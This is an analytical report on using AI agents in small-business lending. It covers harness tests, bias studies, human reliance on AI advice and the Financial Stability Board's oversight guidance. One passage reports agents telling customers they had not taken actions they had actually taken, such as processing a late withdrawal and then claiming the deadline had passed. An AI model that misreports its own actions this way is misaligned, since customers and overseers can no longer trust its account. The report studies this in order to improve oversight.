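| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Policy by search | Long history | Reviewer |
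|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 88.5 | 84.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 91.7 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
| gemma-4-31b | 93.6 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| All four | 90.5 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 92.1 |

The Qwen model got 18 more cases right with a reviewer than when it had to search for the policy, a difference of 11.5 percentage points. A bank comparing the four models would have ranked it last with policy by search and first with a reviewer. The harness made no detectable difference for deepseek-v4.1-flash.

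There is good evidence that a harness can matter a lot for a particular model. The evidence about rankings is weaker, because neighbouring models' margins of error overlap and the test of whether harnesses affect models differently narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Huyut also cites a six-model study by Gringras in which the harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in measured safety. That is consistent with Huyut's own averages across all four models, which differ by only 4.8 points between harnesses. These averages are of little help to a bank, though, because it deploys one model in one harness.

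Adding a reviewer was the most effective change. It cut the share of cases with a violation from 9.6% with the plain tool loop to 6.4%. Huyut had predicted that the agents would also refuse legitimate requests more often, but they didn't. With the reviewer, the model had to process about 1.8 times as much input text.

A reviewing model's accuracy may also depend on what it sees. When Luo and colleagues asked Claude Fable to check another model's orders, it accepted 6% of the bad ones. This rate rose to 15% when it could also read the trader's explanation, and fell to under 2% when it was instructed to check the order explicitly. The effect was clear only for Claude Fable, but a bank could reasonably have its reviewer check the figures before it reads the memo.

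Other changes had smaller effects. In the search harness, agents broke a rule in 17.1% of cases when the search missed the relevant section and in 10.3% when it found it. The long customer history raised the violation rate from 9.6% to 11.1%. The rate was 9.7% with pressure and 8.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Most failures came from rules that require counting days. In every harness, agents got only about two-thirds of the loan-withdrawal cases right, and the reviewer didn't help, plausibly because it miscounted in the same way. Loan files contain many such rules. A bank might require statements from the last 90 days or at least two years of trading. Ordinary date software would count the days more reliably than another call to a language model.

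Some agents also misreported what they had done. In 26% of the 287 cases with a violation, two language-model judges agreed that the agent had told the customer it had not taken an action that it had taken. Typically, it processed a late withdrawal and then said it could not do so because the deadline had passed. Someone reading only the conversation would have marked this as a correct refusal. The scripted second message may have prompted some of these denials, so the percentage is approximate.

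Huyut tested mid-sized models with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and stronger models may well count days correctly. The result about harnesses could also be different for stronger models, which is a reason for a bank to test the combination of model and harness it plans to use.

### What a good score leaves open

Huyut's first pilot was too easy. It had an 11-section manual, and customers gave the number of days since they signed. The models got at least 97% of cases right in every harness, so a bank that stopped there would have found almost nothing to fix. Huyut then lengthened the manual, replaced day counts with calendar dates, and added combined requests and the second customer message. Scores fell to around 90%.

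In FraudBench, four agents given the relevant documents handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of the fraud attempts safely. All of them did worst on money mules, people who move criminal money through their own accounts, and each stopped only one or two of the nine attempts. Some attacks can be recognized only from the whole conversation, such as when a caller admits that the money belongs to somebody else and later asks for an ordinary transfer between their own accounts. The results are preliminary, with one run per task and a language model as the judge. The test also includes no honest customers, so its scores would overstate the performance of an agent that refused everybody.

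*MortarBench* (2026) is closer to the bakery's file. It gives an agent a mortgage applicant's bank statements and own description of their finances, and asks questions such as how much the applicant owes in unsecured loans. Since bank statements have no standard format, the agent has to interpret the entries and then add them up. But a bank couldn't infer from even a high score how well its agent reads a small firm's accounts, follows the bank's own list of policy exceptions or handles the bank's scanned leases.

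Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, draw on experience of validating such systems at financial institutions. They argue that banks should not approve a system on benchmark scores alone, because the scores are a poor measure of failures such as missing a document, misusing a tool or not escalating a case when the agent should have. A bank can look for these failures by running the complete system on its own closed files. The test should include awkward files, such as one with a van sale in the notes, and experienced officers should agree on the right findings beforehand.

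A good test result can also become outdated when the deployment changes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks certify each deployment separately. (Hsu is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks.) A profile would cover a particular model version, harness, set of tools and set of access rights, and a significant change to any of them could void it or require new tests. A failed safety requirement would block the profile however good the average score. Under one proposed test, a bank's claim that staff approve an agent's actions fails if the logs show staff accepting them by reflex. The proposal has no results yet, and the profiles would not cover fairness.

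### Race in mortgage recommendations

Besides rules, a model can learn associations from its training text that no bank would write into its policy. In an early test, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications, changing only the applicant's race and credit score. The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and proposed interest rates about 0.35 percentage points higher. Telling the model to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap by about 60%.

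Newer models do better in tests that signal race through the applicant's name. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They put 40 names on each of 12 consumer credit files, and did the same for job applications and medical cases. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant racial difference in ratings, decisions or rankings. Their data rule out a gap in ratings as large as one reported earlier for charitable aid, but do not rule out a gap that large in rankings of loan applicants. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, also covered lending, but found a consistent ordering of groups only in hiring, where the differences were small and white men came last.

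Hiring tests suggest that the change came with newer models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), GPT-3.5 favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant difference. Some models in between slightly favoured Black applicants.

Morla and colleagues also identified an error, made in their own earlier draft, that can make random variation look like bias. If scores vary only by chance, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of six groups is about 2.25 times the expected gap between two runs. An audit that compares these two gaps directly will therefore show a large disparity where none exists.

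But race can enter a file through an address as well as a name. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gave four small models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. One version kept the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income, and the other used those of a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's own finances stayed the same. Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications with the original neighbourhood data and 34.0% with the mostly white neighbourhood's data.

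One of the three models was a version of Llama fine-tuned for finance. Its average gap was 8.8 points, compared with 12.0 for the general Llama model, so financial training had not removed the problem. In several comparisons, it also cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the files contained no credit history.

The fourth model, Mistral, denied both versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the white-neighbourhood versions. Applicants can't correct or dispute "Other", and an audit of approval rates alone would have missed the difference.

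Instructions to be fair worked much less reliably here than in Bowen and colleagues' experiment. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1 points.

These results don't contradict the findings about names. Agarwal and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and stated the neighbourhood's minority share outright. They also left out credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood, and used a prompt format that most of the models weren't trained on. These studies don't show which difference matters most. A bank that runs a small model on its own computers should worry more about the neighbourhood results than one that uses a leading commercial model, but both should test with their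 own files.

A model can also contain biased associations even when its approval rates are equal. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. It approved 27.3% of those with typically white names and 27.1% of those with typically Black names. The researchers then measured the average difference between the model's internal states for the two groups. When they added a strongly amplified version of this difference at certain points inside the model, nearly all the approvals they tested for white-named applicants turned into denials. This isn't evidence of unfair decisions in ordinary use, which involves no such intervention, but it suggests that the model had learned not to act on an association it still contained.

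Deliberate fine-tuning brought the association out again. Tripathy and Buckmann made a model with 12 billion parameters discriminate consistently, using only 500 pairs of applications and 5,888 trainable parameters. A bank that fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat its fairness tests afterwards, even if the original model passed.

### Does sector knowledge justify deference?

The argument that bank officers should defer to an agent's recommendations because it knows the sector relies on several separate premises, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

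The best-supported premise is that the agent can find and state the bank's rules. When the manual was in the prompt, Huyut's agents handled most kinds of explicit rule almost perfectly, and they never failed an identity check in any harness. The evidence is weaker when the agent has to search for the rule.

The argument also depends on the agent applying the rule correctly to the particular borrower. Agents do this for many simple rules but fail too often on others, especially those that need a calculation. Ordinary software could probably fix much of that weakness. But it won't help if the agent never notices the van sale, and tests of rule-following provide little evidence about whether it will.

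Another assumption is that irrelevant facts don't influence the recommendation. The evidence is encouraging for names and recent large models but discouraging for neighbourhoods and small models. A bank can't know which result applies to its own agent without testing it.

There is very little evidence that an agent judges well when the rules don't settle a case. Most of these tests need an answer key, so they leave out cases like the café's letter, on which good officers disagree. To test judgement, a bank could compare the agent's views with those of several experienced officers who hadn't seen the agent's, and later with how the loans turned out. The second comparison takes years and covers only the loans the bank made.

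Even if all of this were true, officers should defer to the agent only if they decide better by adopting its recommendation than by weighing it against their own reading of the file. These studies didn't test loan officers, so they don't show this, and it doesn't follow from the agent being right more often than officers are. Suppose the agent is right on 95 files in 100 and an officer on 90. Deferring loses a useful check if the officer would have caught four of the agent's five mistakes, but loses nothing if the officer would have missed all five. Whether officers should defer also depends on how well they can tell good advice from advice that merely sounds expert.

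For now, an officer can reasonably accept the agent's statement that the minimum ratio is 1.25, provided the memo links to the current policy. But the officer still needs to open the accounts before accepting that the bakery meets that minimum.

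## How recommendations change the people who read them

By the time an officer opens the bakery's accounts, they have usually read the agent's memo, which can affect what they look for and how they interpret what they find. Reliance is the extent to which advice moves a person's judgement. If the bank records the officer's view before and after the advice, it can calculate:

reliance = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

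Suppose an officer puts the bakery's chance of default at 10%, the agent puts it at 30%, and the officer settles on 15%. Reliance is (15 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.25. A value of 0 means the officer ignored the agent, and a value of 1 means they adopted its figure. Either choice could be a mistake, depending on whether the agent was right.

### Automation bias, anchoring and algorithm aversion

Automation bias includes both accepting a system's output without enough checking and missing what the system fails to flag. An officer may follow up on every risk in the memo and still miss the van sale because the memo doesn't mention it.

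Anchoring is the pull of a starting figure on a later estimate, and it can affect even an officer who checks carefully. It has little effect on the coverage ratio, because removing the van sale gives 1.15 regardless of the memo's figure, but it matters more for a forecast of the second shop's sales. An officer who would have forecast $220,000 alone might settle on $270,000 after reading the agent's forecast of $300,000. Telling this officer to check the file may not help, because they have already checked it.

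Experts don't always anchor on an algorithm's predictions. In a field experiment in college admissions, Lee, Alvero and colleagues found that arbitrary changes in the predictions barely affected experts' decisions (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026).

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give advice less weight than its track record justifies because it comes from a machine. An officer who once saw the agent miscount a deadline and now disregards only its date calculations has learned something useful about the agent, but one who also disregards its reading of leases may be averse.

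Appropriate reliance means following the agent when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. This definition is too strict for judging an officer on one file. If an applicant forged an invoice so well that nobody could have spotted it, an officer who followed the agent's mistaken recommendation acted reasonably, yet the reliance was inappropriate under the definition. Appropriate reliance is better measured over many files, by the share of right recommendations that officers follow and the share of wrong ones that they override.

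### When review adds mistakes

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 recommendations a week for the bank and gets 50 wrong. Officers catch 30% of these, or 15, and let 35 through. They also wrongly override 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, or 19. The bank ends up with 35 + 19 = 54 wrong decisions, four more than if nobody had reviewed the recommendations.

In general, let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that officers catch, and s the share of right ones that they spoil. The share of wrong decisions after review is:

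e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

Review reduces mistakes only if this is smaller than e, which simplifies to:

e × c > (1 − e) × s

In words, officers must catch more errors than they spoil good recommendations. Dividing both sides by e × s gives c / s > (1 − e) / e. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, the catch rate must exceed 95 / 5 = 19 times the spoil rate. The officers' rates of 30% and 2% give a ratio of only 15.

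| Agent's error rate | Catch rate must exceed spoil rate by a factor of | Highest spoil rate at which catching 30% breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 19 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.3% |

Review therefore becomes harder to justify on this count as the agent improves. If the agent were wrong on 100 files, the same officers would catch 30 errors and wrongly overturn 18 correct recommendations, leaving 88 wrong decisions. Their review would reduce wrong decisions with that agent but increases them with the better one, even though their skill is the same. In practice, the rates at which officers catch and introduce errors may also change, since people might follow a more accurate agent more readily.

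The count also gives every mistake the same weight, though some cost more than others. Suppose each of the 15 errors caught was a bad loan that would have lost $40,000, and each of the 19 spoiled recommendations was a good loan that would have earned $5,000. Review then saves $600,000 and costs $95,000, before salaries. It could instead lose money if officers mostly override sound refusals. The bank's accounts also leave out the harm to applicants it wrongly refuses.

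A bank can't calculate its catch rate from a log of overrides alone. Here, the log would contain 15 good overrides and 19 bad ones, but not the 35 errors that officers accepted. To estimate how many errors officers accepted, the bank has to re-examine a random sample of the recommendations they followed. It should judge each one on the information in the file at the time, because a sound loan can still end in default.

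### Experiments with scores and grades

Some of the evidence on these rates predates language-model agents. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an experiment in which 732 members of the public each read 40 short profiles of real Lending Club borrowers and estimated the chance that each borrower would default. The study's risk model scored 0.71 on the standard ranking measure, the same as CredWise.

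Participants earned more for more accurate estimates. Each estimate scored 1 minus its squared error, so a 30% estimate of default risk for a borrower who defaulted would score 1 − (0.3 − 1)² = 0.51.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Borrower's profile only | 0.757 |
| Profile and the model's risk score | 0.802 |
| Profile first, then the risk score after making an estimate | 0.813 |
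| Profile and risk score, then the loan's actual outcome | 0.779 |
| The model alone, with no participant | 0.823 |

The risk score helped people, but they still did worse than the model, however the score was presented. They also couldn't tell how accurate their own estimates or the model's were. In two of the groups, including the one that made an estimate before seeing the score, more confident participants did worse. Telling people which facts had raised or lowered the score didn't improve their estimates overall, but only the group given this explanation relied more on the model where it was more accurate.

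*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The experiment recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The bankers' pay depended on how much money an applicant they chose had returned to a lender in an earlier game. Some participants chose without AI grades, some saw grades from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others saw grades from an AI that favoured men and Germans.

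Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, because most participants would have earned more by always following the AI. The grades still affected whom participants favoured. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI they favoured men. Participants followed the two AIs equally often, although the instructions had told them which one might lead them to discriminate.

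The experiment suggests that bank officers can override an AI this often without being an effective check on it. Participants rejected a lot of good advice and still absorbed some of the bias. However, the setting was artificial, because participants knew only a few facts about each applicant, while real officers have a file to read.

### Do written reasons help people catch errors?

The well-written reasons in an agent's memo could expose a mistake or make it more convincing.

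The most favourable result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which tested people on reasoning questions from the US law-school admission test. Every group saw an AI's answer, but the kind of support differed between groups.

| Support | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
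| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI alone was right 60% of the time. People who read the language model's reasons did better than the AI, and every other group did worse. Even so, those who read the reasons caught only 47.5% of the AI's errors, and their spoil rate was 10.8%. Their ratio of catch rate to spoil rate was therefore 4.4, which is more than enough to improve on an AI that is wrong 40% of the time, but far below the 19 needed for an agent with a 5% error rate.

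*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Its AI combined several types of data and was correct in 75% of trials. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data. The extra material increased how often people followed correct advice, from 67.8% to 77.4%, but reduced how often they overrode wrong advice, from 43.8% to 35.4%.

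Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9% of trials because participants followed both good and bad advice more often, and most of the advice was good. They hadn't become better at telling the two apart. Following the advice every time would have produced appropriate reliance in 75% of trials.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or the explanations were inconsistent. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

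*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which some loan evaluators saw the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that seeing the factors made evaluators' overrides more accurate, though not much more frequent, because they noticed when the factors contradicted each other. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm too often made worse decisions.

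Perhaps these findings differ because written reasons help when the reader can see the flaw in them. On a reasoning test, everything needed to check an argument is on the page. But a paragraph in the bakery's memo explaining that cash flow of $78,000 comfortably covers payments of $60,000 contains no contradiction, because the van sale is in another document. The officer would be more likely to catch the omission if the memo linked the $78,000 to the line in the accounts and listed any one-off income included in that figure.

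Readers also respond to features that are poor indicators of correctness. In a question-answering task, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the presence of quotations in an AI's answer predicted people's choices with 70% accuracy but was only a weak sign that the answer was right. Explicit use of evidence was the only feature that ranked among the ten best predictors of both trust and correctness.

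Writing style also affects how people judge a recommendation. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) showed 285 US adults financial advice in the style of an expert, an AI or an online community, with the recommendation unchanged. Style had the strongest effect on how they judged the message and its safety, and they preferred the expert style even without a label naming the source. Credit officers may be harder to impress than these consumers, but an agent can write like an experienced credit analyst even when it has misread the lease.

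A banker's involvement can have a similar effect on customers. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank and found that customers followed AI investment advice more when a banker had the final say. The banker's involvement didn't lower the quality of the advice.

More direct evidence about loan officers should come from trials now under way. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025) is a registered trial of a language-model assistant with 200 loan officers and 5,000 applications, which runs until September 2027. *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations* (Castro, 2026) is a registered trial in 40 bank branches. All the branches get a generative AI tool for credit assessment, and half also get a colleague who helps staff use it.

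### Testing the remedies

Green and Chen's experiment gives good support for having people make their own judgment before they see the advice. People who made their own estimate first scored 0.813, compared with 0.802 for those who saw the model's risk score straight away. Part of this gain seems to have come from learning, as people compared their estimates with the model's and got better at judging later borrowers. The estimates they made before seeing the model's score for a borrower averaged 0.799, compared with 0.757 for people who never saw any scores.

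A bank could keep most of the time savings by requiring a first judgement only on a random sample of files, or only on one question, such as how much of the cash flow will recur. These judgements would also give the bank the figures it needs to measure reliance.

The evidence for showing the AI's confidence is weaker. In the law-school test, people who saw probabilities were slightly less accurate than those who saw only the answer. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to decide on simplified versions of real applications. Some saw the AI's numerical risk score, and others saw only whether the score was above or below 50%. Decisions were 4 percentage points more accurate with the simpler signal than with the full score, and 6 points more accurate than with no AI. Cut-offs of 30% and 70% worked less well, so the benefit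 depended on the choice of cut-off.

In that experiment, the loan specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so departing from it could only make them less accurate. But a bank that expects its officers to find facts like the van sale has a reason to keep showing them the number, because it tells them which borrowers are near the threshold and deserve a closer look.

Warnings seem to have little effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also summarises an experiment with 400 people that tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. The warnings affected people's awareness more than their behaviour. Making the advice harder to use could reduce reliance on it, but didn't help people tell good advice from bad.

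In Green and Chen's experiment, telling participants how each loan turned out made their predictions worse. A loan either defaults or doesn't, and participants who saw these outcomes began to make extreme predictions, such as a 0% chance of default. A bank could give loan officers clearer feedback by adding memos with known mistakes to their queue, recording whether they catch the mistakes, and withdrawing the memos before any decision takes effect. An officer who missed a mistake would learn that the memo was factually wrong, which a later default wouldn't show.

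In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), 196 students received eight AI suggestions about their writing, some with known flaws such as an invalid inference. One group had to justify accepting or rejecting each suggestion, while another could choose without giving reasons. A bank could run the same comparison with AI suggestions about loan memos.

Planting errors in the agent's memos measures directly how often officers catch them, but a precise estimate requires many such memos. If officers catch the errors in 30 of 100 memos, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. At ten planted memos a week, reaching 100 takes ten weeks. The planted errors should also resemble the agent's real mistakes. A typing error in the borrower's name would test whether officers read the memo, but not whether they open the accounts.

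### What officers know that the agent doesn't

The argument for letting officers override an agent's recommendation is strongest when they know something that isn't in the file. For example, a baker's landlord might have told the relationship manager that the building is for sale, and the agent can't take that into account until someone writes it down.

An early test gave lenders more freedom to use such knowledge. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with Credit2B, a platform that recommends credit limits to suppliers whose customers pay after delivery. In December 2018 they gave a random half of 428 lenders a slider for adjusting the recommended limit, and told them to use it when they had private information about a customer. (The journal version is *Machine plus man* (2020).)

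Over the next two months, the share of credit that became overdue fell 13% more among lenders with the slider than among the others. The improvement came mainly from private firms without social media accounts, about which the model presumably had less information. However, lenders with the slider had worse payment results with customers who had many competing suppliers. Their total orders also grew much more, so they may have accepted riskier customers to win sales. The study was short and concerned trade credit, and lenders without the slider could also depart from the model to some extent.

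*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines small-business loans from 2024 at a Chinese lender. The lender's AI draws on more than 20,000 variables, uses language models for some of its analysis, and writes a report recommending approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer reads the report, talks to the applicant for about half an hour and then decides.

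Officers often overrode the AI, which had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved. On average, their decisions earned less than the AI's recommendations would have, by about 0.5% of the amount lent, but they did better than the AI on 52% of loans. These comparisons rely on estimates of what the AI's terms would have earned, and they leave out applications that officers refused, so a sound refusal of a business like the bakery wouldn't count in the officers' favour.

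Officers added more value when their written comments recorded information such as family support for the borrower or the reason for a lawsuit. They did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, were handling a complex application, were tired, or were deciding at the end of a Friday. Closeness to a borrower can therefore give an officer useful information but also make the officer too lenient.

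Evidence from elsewhere is similarly mixed. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a randomised experiment on car loans, found that algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the human underwriters did worse on complex and risky ones, so complexity alone is a poor reason to prefer human judgement.

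Rich information and explanations may work best together. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a field experiment at an Asian microloan company in which evaluators made better decisions when they had both extensive information about the borrower and the machine's explanations.

A bank could ask officers to state the fact behind each override, preferably one missing from the memo. They might then override less often but more accurately. Suppose they now catch only 20% of the 50 errors, or 10, and wrongly override 0.5% of the 950 right recommendations, or about 5. The bank then makes about 45 wrong decisions, compared with 54 before and 50 without review. These rates are hypothetical, but they show that officers can catch fewer errors and still improve the result. The bank should also add the new fact to the file so the agent can use it when the loan is up for renewal.

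### Losing the skill to check

An officer who has analysed hundreds of bakeries may notice that one bakery's cash flow includes the sale of a van, because the figure looks too high for a shop of that size. If the agent does the analysis instead, experienced officers may lose this ability and new ones may never acquire it, which is usually called deskilling.

Two studies support some steps in this argument. In Chen and colleagues' data, officers added less value when they had no experience of the borrower's industry. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, specialists with less time in the industry made worse decisions without AI and gained more from using it. Experience therefore seems to matter for checking recommendations, but neither study shows that people lose skill by using an agent.

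Green and Chen's results suggest the opposite in the short run, since people who compared their own estimates with the model's got better at the task. But these people made an estimate each time. An officer who only reads finished memos gets much less of that practice, so the result may not apply to them.

An institution can also lose expertise when people leave. The Chinese lender automated all its decisions in 2021. When it brought human judgement back in mid-2023, it hired a different group of loan officers.

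A reasonable conjecture is that a better agent will speed up the loss of skill. If 20 officers share the 1,000 weekly files, each sees 50. With an agent that is wrong 5% of the time, an officer sees two or three faulty memos a week. At 1%, an officer sees one every two weeks and may not recognise it. If officers caught only 20% of the agent's errors instead of 30%, and the agent was still wrong on 50 files, wrong decisions in the running example would rise from 54 to 59.

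A bank can test for deskilling by having a random group of officers analyse some files without the agent each week, while the others always use it. After a year, both groups analyse the same unfamiliar files without the agent. All officers should take a similar test before the agent is introduced, because the bank can't measure their original skill afterwards.

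## What makes human oversight effective

In its June 2026 draft, the Financial Stability Board judges human oversight by whether it improves decisions, prevents harm or provides redress. The Board lists the belief that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" among the misconceptions that weaken control of AI. For example, an officer who has lost the habit of reading accounts can still sign every memo, and the bank's records will show that a person approved each loan. A bank therefore has to choose what its staff review and then check whether their review changes the results.

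### Six forms of oversight

The Board describes six common forms of oversight. They differ mainly in when a person acts, and a bank can use several at once. The lending examples below are illustrative.

| Form | In small-business lending | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop: a person approves every decision before it takes effect | An officer signs each loan | Errors the officer doesn't look for |
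| Human-on-the-loop: a person steps in periodically or when something triggers it | The agent approves routine loans and passes doubtful files to an officer | Errors that set off no trigger |
| Human-in-command: people set the agent's scope and guardrails without approving individual decisions | The credit committee lets the agent approve loans up to $50,000 for existing customers and studies the results each month | A wrong decision in a single case |
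| AI-in-the-loop: another AI system monitors the work and alerts a person | A second model compares each memo with the accounts and flags one-off income | Errors that both models make |
| Kill switch: a person halts the agent or reduces its powers | The head of credit withdraws the agent's power to approve, and it goes back to drafting memos | Harm done before anyone uses the switch |
| Contestability: a customer can appeal to a person | The baker disputes a refusal, and another officer rereads the file | Errors in the customer's favour |

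The term "human-in-the-loop" describes only where the person stands in the process, so it is not necessarily the strictest form of oversight, though it sounds like it. The Board suggests it where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health-insurance claim. But a committee that carefully studies 300 closed files may learn more about an agent than officers who sign 1,000 memos a week without opening the accounts.

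Contestability works only for customers who have a reason to complain. If the agent leaves out the van sale and the bank approves the loan, the baker won't appeal, even though the debt may be more than the business can repay.

AI-in-the-loop is the newest of the six. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that some securities regulators are also experimenting with it, under the name "AI as a judge". In Huyut's simulated bank, a second copy of the model reduced rule violations but did not help with miscounted deadlines. A bank would probably do better to use a different model as the monitor and ordinary software for the arithmetic.

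### Ability, authority and incentive

The Board considers oversight meaningful when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. An officer reviewing the bakery's loan has the ability if they can read a set of accounts and know that the proceeds from selling a van don't count as recurring cash. They have the authority if they can refuse the loan without asking the manager who wants it made. They have the incentive if catching the problem benefits them, or at least doesn't harm them.

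Banks can easily weaken the incentive by accident. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of files handled loses money by taking the time to read the accounts in a file. Asking officers to write down the fact behind each override may improve their overrides, but it also makes agreeing quicker than overriding. A bank can narrow that gap by also asking officers to write one line on what they checked for a random sample of the cases where they agreed. The Board suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions, which is harder to measure than speed.

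The test should list time and independent information separately from ability, because different people in a bank control them. "Ability" could be read to include both, since nobody can check a file in three minutes or find a van sale in a memo that omits it. But a training department looks after officers' skills, whoever sets staffing levels controls their time, and whoever designs the harness and the screen controls what they see. If a bank certified every officer as able and then doubled their workload, the officers could lose the time they need to check files even though the training department had done its job.

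To check whether the officer has independent information, the bank can ask whether the officer could have discovered the van sale if the agent had never mentioned it. Access to the original accounts would make that possible, but a second summary built from the same extracted figures would not, even if another agent wrote it.

Meeting all five conditions doesn't guarantee good oversight. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were free to reject bad grades and had a financial reason to do so, but they still absorbed some of the AI's bias. A bank can use the conditions to work out what to fix when oversight fails, but it has to measure how many errors people catch to know whether oversight is failing.

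### What changed between June and October

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) represents banks and other capital-markets firms through trade bodies in Europe, Asia and North America. In its July response to the draft, it argued that supervisors should assess human oversight by whether it works in practice, rather than whether a review step formally exists. It also asked the Board to avoid wording that could require human oversight in every case. It said that automated controls, alerts, comparisons with other models and independent testing may work well for lower-risk uses and internal productivity tools, and may be easier to sustain than manual reviews that add no value.

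GFMA's members would save money by reviewing less, and its letter contains no data on how many errors the automated alternatives catch. The standard it proposes is still a good one, provided banks also apply it to those alternatives, because an untested alert is no better than a sign-off from someone who hasn't read the document.

It is harder to settle who decides which uses are lower risk. GFMA wants firms to develop their own ways of assessing materiality, meaning how much a use of AI matters to the bank and its customers. A bank could then classify a memo-drafting agent as a productivity tool even if its officers approve whatever the memo recommends. A bank that uses its own method should at least base the classification on evidence of how much the agent influences decisions, rather than on the product description.

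The Board published its final guidance on 15 October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the practices remain voluntary, and banks can adapt them to their size, complexity and risks. The Express Tribune reports that the Board now calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses. The June draft already asked banks to fit oversight to the risk of each use, so this is mostly a change of emphasis.

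Another revision, with more practical effect, recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The draft had already suggested human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's original scope, and approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value. It had also proposed triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another. The October text makes approval triggers a separate recommendation, though banks still have to choose the thresholds.

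The Board dropped the advice on "synthetic employees", which was to adapt human-resources controls to agents. GFMA had objected to the phrase but accepted that some controls on agents may resemble those on staff. The Board attributed its stronger recommendations on agents to the consultation feedback, growing interest among financial firms and the technology's distinct risks, so GFMA's letter was probably one of several influences.

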